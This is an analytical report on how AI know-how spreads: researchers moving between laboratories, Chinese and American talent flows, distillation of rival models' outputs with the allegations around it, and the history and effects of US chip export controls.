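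A laboratory needs skilled staff even to use what others publish. In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm's people already know, so doing its own research also helps a firm learn from other firms' research. That fits Cottier's estimate that only the three to seven best laboratories could have copied GPT-3 for $2 million, even though OpenAI had published its design.

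In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to study hiring at some 16,000 American companies. They estimated that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had invested heavily in AI, with gains two to three times as large as those from hiring ordinary IT workers. But the gains came mainly from recruits whose previous employers had few layers of management and experimented constantly.

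Successful companies might attract better recruits, so Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect who can change employers. California generally doesn't enforce them, and about 85% of the job postings at leading American laboratories are in San Francisco (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*), so a researcher there can join a rival without moving house.

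### Moves between American laboratories

The newest figures come from the data company Zeki, which used public information in August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers, executives or interns. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Together, these three direct competitors took 60% of the leavers.

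The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many new employees stayed for at least two years. Its figures cover all staff, not only researchers, and Meta's figure covers the whole company.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Researchers hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
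| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Fast-growing companies hire many people per departure even if their staff leave at an ordinary rate. Since 2022, Anthropic's research staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. At those rates, the ratios in the table imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its researchers in a year and OpenAI about 21%. This rough calculation suggests that growth explains only part of Anthropic's advantage. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one.

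Anthropic has therefore probably gained more know-how from its rivals than it has lost to them, and in June 2026 it took the lead in capability. Its success could also have attracted researchers, because people like to join a company that is doing well. Axios reports that top researchers weigh money, access to computing power, a company's prospects and trust in its leaders. If the best researchers choose companies with more computing power, some of the apparent effect of talent is due to computing power.

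Hiring also tends to reinforce itself. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues studied AI hiring in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of firms received 73% of AI workers who changed employers in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet the best-connected firms lost their positions more often in AI hiring than in other kinds of hiring. The researchers identified AI jobs by keywords, so their data include banks and retailers as well as laboratories.

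Secrecy may make researchers leave sooner. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind lost researchers as it tightened its rules on publishing, which had made the laboratory less attractive to those who wanted to publish. If he is right, the rules that kept some of DeepMind's methods out of journals also led some of the people who knew those methods to leave.

### The transformer's authors

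"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom eventually left Google, but the transformer spread without them. OpenAI built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 before it hired any of the eight. The first, Łukasz Kaiser, joined in mid-2021. But OpenAI already had people who could make good use of the paper, including its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on neural translation at Google.

Most of the other authors founded companies. Aidan Gomez started Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Ashish Vaswani co-founded Essential AI, whose team Nvidia took on in June 2026. Noam Shazeer helped build Google's early chatbot LaMDA but left in 2021, frustrated at how slowly Google was turning it into a product, according to Fortune (2026). He co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. These companies had inventors of the field's central method but much less compute than Google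 or OpenAI, and none has set a capability record.

Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and some of his researchers (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). He became a co-leader of Gemini, which briefly took the capability lead in March 2025. By then Google had also merged its laboratories and increased its spending, so the timing cannot show how much he contributed. In June 2026 he left again, this time for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced he was joining Anthropic.

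### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic's founding is better evidence that people carry methods, because a group with shared experience left OpenAI together. In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research there, started the company with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws. Anthropic had an assistant trained with RLHF by April 2022 and first took the capability record in early 2024, about three years after its founding.

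The founders' reputations also attracted money. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first year, more than twice Cottier's estimate of what the whole GPT-3 project cost, and later got billions from Amazon and Google. Its history shows that experienced people with enough compute can build a new leading laboratory, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the people and how much from the compute.

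A single researcher can make a difference at a laboratory that already has the compute. When Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, he may have brought mainly a belief in scale.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta tried to gain this kind of experience quickly. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Wang and colleagues cite reports of pay packages worth $200 million to $500 million. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match such offers because he thought that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Keenable's *The AI talent war*, an incomplete, automatically compiled list of publicly reported moves, shows 13 researchers joining Meta in June 2025, eight of them from OpenAI.

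Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October. Muse Wonder, which came out 16 months after the June hires, was still well behind the frontier, even though Meta had experienced recruits and plenty of chips.

There are several possible reasons. Meta's recruits came from different laboratories, whereas Anthropic's founders had worked together for years. The recruits also had to work with Meta's existing data and software. A researcher who left OpenAI in June 2025 knew its methods only up to that month, and the frontier has moved a long way since. Nobody knows how Meta would have done without the new staff. Sixteen months may also be too short a trial, since Anthropic took three years to reach first place.

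### Where leading researchers train and work

Evidence on how researchers move between countries usually comes from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, treats people with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and uses the country of their first degree as a stand-in for nationality. MacroPolo has since closed, but in 2026 The Economist applied its method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

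| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Remain in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025, so "top researcher" now covers many more people. The number at American institutions probably rose even as their share fell. The Economist also notes that Chinese scientists may need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work for laboratories that publish little. The 2025 figures therefore probably exaggerate China's position at the frontier.

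Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 had a Chinese first degree and worked at an American institution. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found that six years later 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

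Newer researchers are returning to China more often. According to The Economist, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned by 2019, and 28% by 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Zeki's data to estimate that America's net inflow of AI authors and inventors fell from a 12-month average of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Zeki doesn't track talent inside China, so the decline doesn't show how many Chinese researchers stayed away. Together, the figures suggest that the United States is keeping its established Chinese researchers but attracting fewer new ones.

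### Pay and experience

Pay is one reason for researchers to stay at American laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays junior researchers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month in 14 monthly payments a year, or about $100,000 to $200,000 annually. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. The lower salaries let DeepSeek hire roughly two or three junior researchers for what one costs in San Francisco.

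Chinese laboratories also hire younger people. Wu and colleagues compared 1,258 technical job postings at ten companies in June 2026. On average, the American laboratories asked for at least 5.5 years of experience and the Chinese ones for 1.6. Part of the difference arises because campus recruitment was counted as zero years. Among postings that named a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4. Chinese laboratories may have few experienced people to choose from, but DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng presents the policy as deliberate and says he "hires on ability, not experience".

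### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced DeepSeek's researchers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and updated their study in June 2026. They looked up where the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers had worked or studied. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation at some point. In the first edition, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), 63% of the researchers with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

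The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as a US failure to retain researchers. But a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will consist mostly of people who work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for measuring retention because they start with people in the United States and follow them over time.

DeepSeek's experience shows that a laboratory can follow closely without hiring many people from abroad. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree. Foreign experience may still have mattered. Of the 31 researchers who appear on all seven papers, Johnston and Zegart list only ten as having been exclusively at Chinese institutions. Internships and research visits may explain much of the difference, since they give a researcher a foreign affiliation but no degree.

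A few returning researchers can also influence many others. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* links each additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17% gain in the quality of nearby local scientists' work. That estimate covers science in general, and better institutions may attract more returnees. Some foreign know-how was also available within China. According to the newsletter College Towns, DeepSeek's team has a strong connection to Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

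DeepSeek's own research had also made its staff better able to use outside ideas. They already had GRPO when o1 appeared, so they were well placed to act on OpenAI's brief outline. They could also learn by reading American papers and using American models without anyone changing jobs, and employment records do not show that learning.

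## Distillation: training on a rival model's answers

A laboratory can also learn from a rival's model by training its own model on the answers. This probably cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold and shortens its lag by perhaps half a year, but the follower has to wait until a stronger model exists. There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories train on American models' answers, but the evidence on how much their best models depend on this is much weaker.

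### How distillation works

A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and throws out the poor answers. It then trains another model, the student, to reproduce the rest token by token, much as in pretraining. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could get repeated use out of one expensive query.

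Strictly speaking, this is not distillation, as Epoch AI points out. The term originally meant training the student on all the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. After the words "tomorrow will be", a teacher might give "sunny" 50%, "cloudy" 30% and "wet" 20%, but its text shows only the word it picked. The two kinds of training use different losses:

Text alone: loss = −ln q(x)

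Full probabilities: loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

Here x is the token the teacher wrote, p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With full probabilities, the student can learn from one example that "cloudy" was a reasonable alternative and "purple" was not. With text alone, it needs many similar examples. Anyone can compute the full probabilities of an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to closed models mostly return only text. Laboratories that copy Claude or GPT therefore have to train on text alone, a less efficient method that most people now also call distillation.

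A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, using it as a reward model. Anthropic says laboratories also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek ran the best-documented test. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the text of the 800,000 examples it had compiled while building R1, about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. The table shows their scores on the AIME, on an easier set of competition problems called MATH, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

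| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion parameters per token) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest lost most of it on the AIME, but still scored three times as high as GPT-4o, a far better model in most other ways. On GPQA, its score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Small students seem to learn methods for solving mathematics problems much more easily than they learn facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

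*DeepSeek-R1* also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after distillation. For a model of this size, training on R1's answers worked better than repeating R1's training, but DeepSeek had to train R1 first.

By the 6 × N × D rule, one pass through the 4 billion tokens takes the largest student about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a four-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. But that student started as a Qwen model, which Alibaba had already pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than pretraining R1's base model, so the student required about as much compute in total as its teacher. Distillation therefore replaced only the reasoning training and the research behind it.

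### A saving of several times, but probably not ten

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves overall. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute than other models to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Because the savings differ so much between the two tests, neither is a reliable guide to general capability.

Epoch AI therefore looked at models tested more broadly. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters. In one comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the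 time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling facts. Savings in tokens or parameters don't convert neatly into savings in compute, but Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

Anthropic's view implies a similar saving. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that the United States led by six to nine months and could have led by 12 to 18 if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, the extra lead of six to nine months corresponds to a saving of about 3.5- to 6.5-fold. But the report gives no method for his estimate, and Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls, so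 the agreement with Epoch AI is only weak support.

Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning. A student model that imitates good answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. When it operates software for hundreds of steps, it will eventually make an error its teacher would not have made, and its training examples will not cover what to do next. In reinforcement learning, the model makes such errors during training and learns from the results. It can also learn to solve problems that no available teacher can solve. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects followers to need their own practice environments and large-scale reinforcement learning, even if distillation gives them a better start.

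### Permitted use and broken terms

Much distillation breaks no rules. Companies routinely distil their own models, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train on its outputs. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Reuters notes in its investigation that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. Breaking a provider's terms may be a breach of contract without being a crime. Anthropic also alleges that Chinese laboratories used fraud to gain access to Claude, which would be a separate offence whatever they did with the answers.

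### The companies' allegations

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies. The table shows the number of exchanges in each report.

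| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and account data, sometimes with help from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The case against MiniMax is the most detailed, because Anthropic was watching before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also matched the timing of the requests to MiniMax's public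 product plans, which matters because an ordinary customer might switch models quickly too. Anthropic competes with all these companies and has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely largely on its word.

The counts also do not show how much the laboratories learned. Using Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve post-training. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens. The September figures are much higher, but some of those exchanges had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers' requests with Claude and saved at least some of these answers for training. Alibaba also used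 Claude to help design models and build practice environments, which is closer to research assistance than to copying answers.

### The US government and Kimi K3

The White House made the same accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He conceded that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

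On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made it possible. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, and American export controls interrupted access until about the end of that month (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). That left a few weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers late in post-training, but those answers cannot explain what Kimi K3 learned in months of earlier training.

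Moonshot probably did train on Claude's answers, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that they came from Fable 5. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had used Claude heavily from May to July, just before and after the release. But it said the campaigns it detected were aimed at Claude's Opus models, which are weaker than Fable. The only distillation case it mentioned involving Fable or the stronger Mythos models was an attempt by Zhipu to copy Fable.

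On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, said in a joint warning that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Billions of tokens could improve post-training considerably, as the models distilled from R1 show, but those models still had to start from a base model, which takes trillions of tokens to train.

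### Other evidence and the Chinese replies

The Reuters investigation does not rely on the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. For example, Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. People who publish a method presumably do not regard it as theft. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not include instructions to copy American models. Most of the projects Reuters describes involved smaller models and old teacher models, so they are little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their best ones.

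Analysts also look for signs of distillation by counting the words and phrases that each model overuses and drawing a family tree from the similarities. One tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. Models can resemble each other even without deliberate distillation, because they all learn from a web that contains a lot of AI-written text.

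DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions in November. DeepSeek had earlier said that it did not deliberately include OpenAI's answers in R1's pretraining data. China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply in September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It added that some American firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards. Most of those models are open-weight, so their developers have usually allowed distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have not. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials were less dismissive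 in private talks in July, saying they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promising nothing specific.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better. A several-fold saving is large, but a lab still needs a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning to benefit from it.

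### The delay of GLM-5.5

If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models, they should slow down when they lose access to them. American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation during 2026, and Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites two unnamed people for the delay, one of whom said that increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but may now need until early 2027 or later because of new limits on its use of chips abroad.

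This is some evidence of dependence, but there are other possible causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing model, and such a jump in size often causes delays by itself. The source may also have reasons to blame American companies. Z.ai also kept improving its models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on the older, smaller model and which Z.ai says performs as well as models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. This suggests that Z.ai can make some progress without a rival model's answers, though it may still have been using answers it had collected earlier.

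A laboratory that is blocked from one rival's models can also distil another's. Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Google's Gemini 4 is only slightly behind the leading models, so Moonshot may lose little by switching unless Google blocks it too. Uren had predicted in July that the American government could do little about distillation, because a large and profitable grey market sells access to American models in China. The reported delay at Z.ai suggests that the companies' own safeguards can at least slow copying.

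### Why copying does not produce a leader

A follower that relies on distillation cannot start until it can use the stronger model, and then it needs time to collect answers and train on them. The leader can lengthen this delay by keeping its best model private. Anthropic has detected no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never opened to the general public.

A student model can still overtake its teacher in principle. A laboratory could combine answers from several models, improve on them with reinforcement learning, and put the compute it has saved into its own research. Its lead would then come from that research, and it would have nobody ahead of it to copy. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation may lead developers to neglect original work and depend on other people's breakthroughs.

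## Export controls: what the evidence implies and what they have done

Anyone with an internet connection can try to collect a rival model's answers, but advanced chips come from a few suppliers that governments can regulate. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Chinese models still trail by only months, but this does not necessarily mean the controls failed, because for most of that time Chinese laboratories could legally buy slightly weakened versions of the best chips or rent the full-strength ones abroad. The United States did not restrict renting until 19 November 2026.

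The controls have probably delayed Chinese laboratories by some months, though nobody has measured how many. They mainly limit how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. Preventing a particular training run is much harder, because a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 needs only about 2,000 advanced chips.

### How the rules changed

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and later the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS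 dropped the test of link speed, so these chips needed licences too.

In December 2024 BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*). The broadest rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), followed a month later. It set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, so the controls went back to covering hardware but not trained models.

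Some later changes loosened the controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own, but that November it suspended the change for a year, according to the Federal Register (2025). In January 2026 it created a way to sell Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, to China. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP, such as the H200, which has about 15,800. It had previously presumed it would refuse them.

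The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay chip deliveries to American customers, and China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test samples. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so on paper Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

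Chinese companies could avoid these controls by renting computing power. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, a Chinese company had needed a licence to have its own advanced chips in Malaysia, but it could pay a Malaysian company to run the same chips for it. The licence requirement itself became unclear after the government abandoned the 2025 rule, and Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether Chinese companies had been able to obtain high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied, but let existing data centres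 keep running.

The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to limit the renting of chips in line with the existing limits on shipping them, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".) A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres working together as one system count as one. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, but American companies are exempt.

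### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon make some of these restrictions law. Its leaders plan to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December. The plan needed only his approval, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text.

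The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's current Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

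The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, found two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose inspections from among several methods, and "periodic" visits would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. It could act sooner, and location checks might catch what inspectors miss, but chips already abroad would be harder to trace.

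### What restricting chips can achieve

If inventions decided who leads, chip controls would restrict the wrong thing. Once Google published the transformer, export controls could not have kept the idea out of China. Even a country short of chips can make full use of improvements that do not depend on scale. In that case, the United States would do better to protect its laboratories' secrets and keep attracting researchers.

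Chip controls hold back the companies that would otherwise compete for first place if AI leadership depends mainly on compute, especially when the important improvements depend on scale. If followers can match the leaders with little compute, controls can only delay them, since the hardware they already have will eventually be enough to reproduce each capability.

The last two can both be true because of the access and performance effects that Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Suppose training a model with some capability costs $1 billion today, and better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost tenfold every year. Through the access effect, a developer with $1 billion to spend gets the capability now, one with $100 million gets it in a year, and one with $10 million in two years. Through the performance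 effect, the largest developer's $1 billion buys a model after two years that would have cost $100 billion at the start. That can keep the largest developer ahead even though everyone else eventually gets the capability it has today.

Chip controls raise the follower's costs. If the developer with $100 million had to pay three times as much for its compute, it would reach the capability about six months later (12 × log 3 / log 10). No such price increase would permanently keep the developer from reaching it. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore advise governments to build defences against dangerous capabilities while only a few large developers have those capabilities.

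The delay would grow if controls completely froze a follower's supply of chips, which they have never come close to doing. In the earlier illustration, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind. If its compute stopped growing while the leader's grew fourfold in a year, the leader would have 40 times as much compute and the lag would grow to about 18 months.

### Four years of leaky controls

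The controls are a rough natural experiment because they restricted Chinese laboratories but not American ones. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that when the controls began, some experts thought the United States was three or more years ahead. By July 2026 the lead seemed to be down to weeks. That is probably an underestimate, since Kimi K3 is about five months behind on the ECI, but the lead has certainly not grown.

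The gap between US and Chinese models might have shrunk further without the controls, and there is no China without controls to compare with. Meta and xAI are a partial comparison, since they could buy any chip they could afford and still fell behind Moonshot's Kimi K3. But their results don't show how Moonshot would have done with the same access.

Chinese laboratories never lost access to advanced chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before October 2022. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a laboratory fares without good chips. After 2023, Chinese companies could still buy less advanced chips, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of them in its latest quarter, according to Faisal. Nvidia has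 stopped selling H200s under licence.

Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips to China's supply. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally.

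Rented chips may have mattered most for the newest models. The Business Times cites a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Its reporting on Moonshot is the best evidence of how much a Chinese laboratory depends on such arrangements. People familiar with the matter said that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

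Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would add about three months to its average lag, rather than doubling it, and six months to its lag just before each release, provided that each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. China's lag would grow less if another company released a good model in between, but the rule applies to those companies too. The forecast comes from unnamed people and concerns a total loss of access. The rule doesn't impose one, since suppliers can apply for licences and smaller rentals remain legal.

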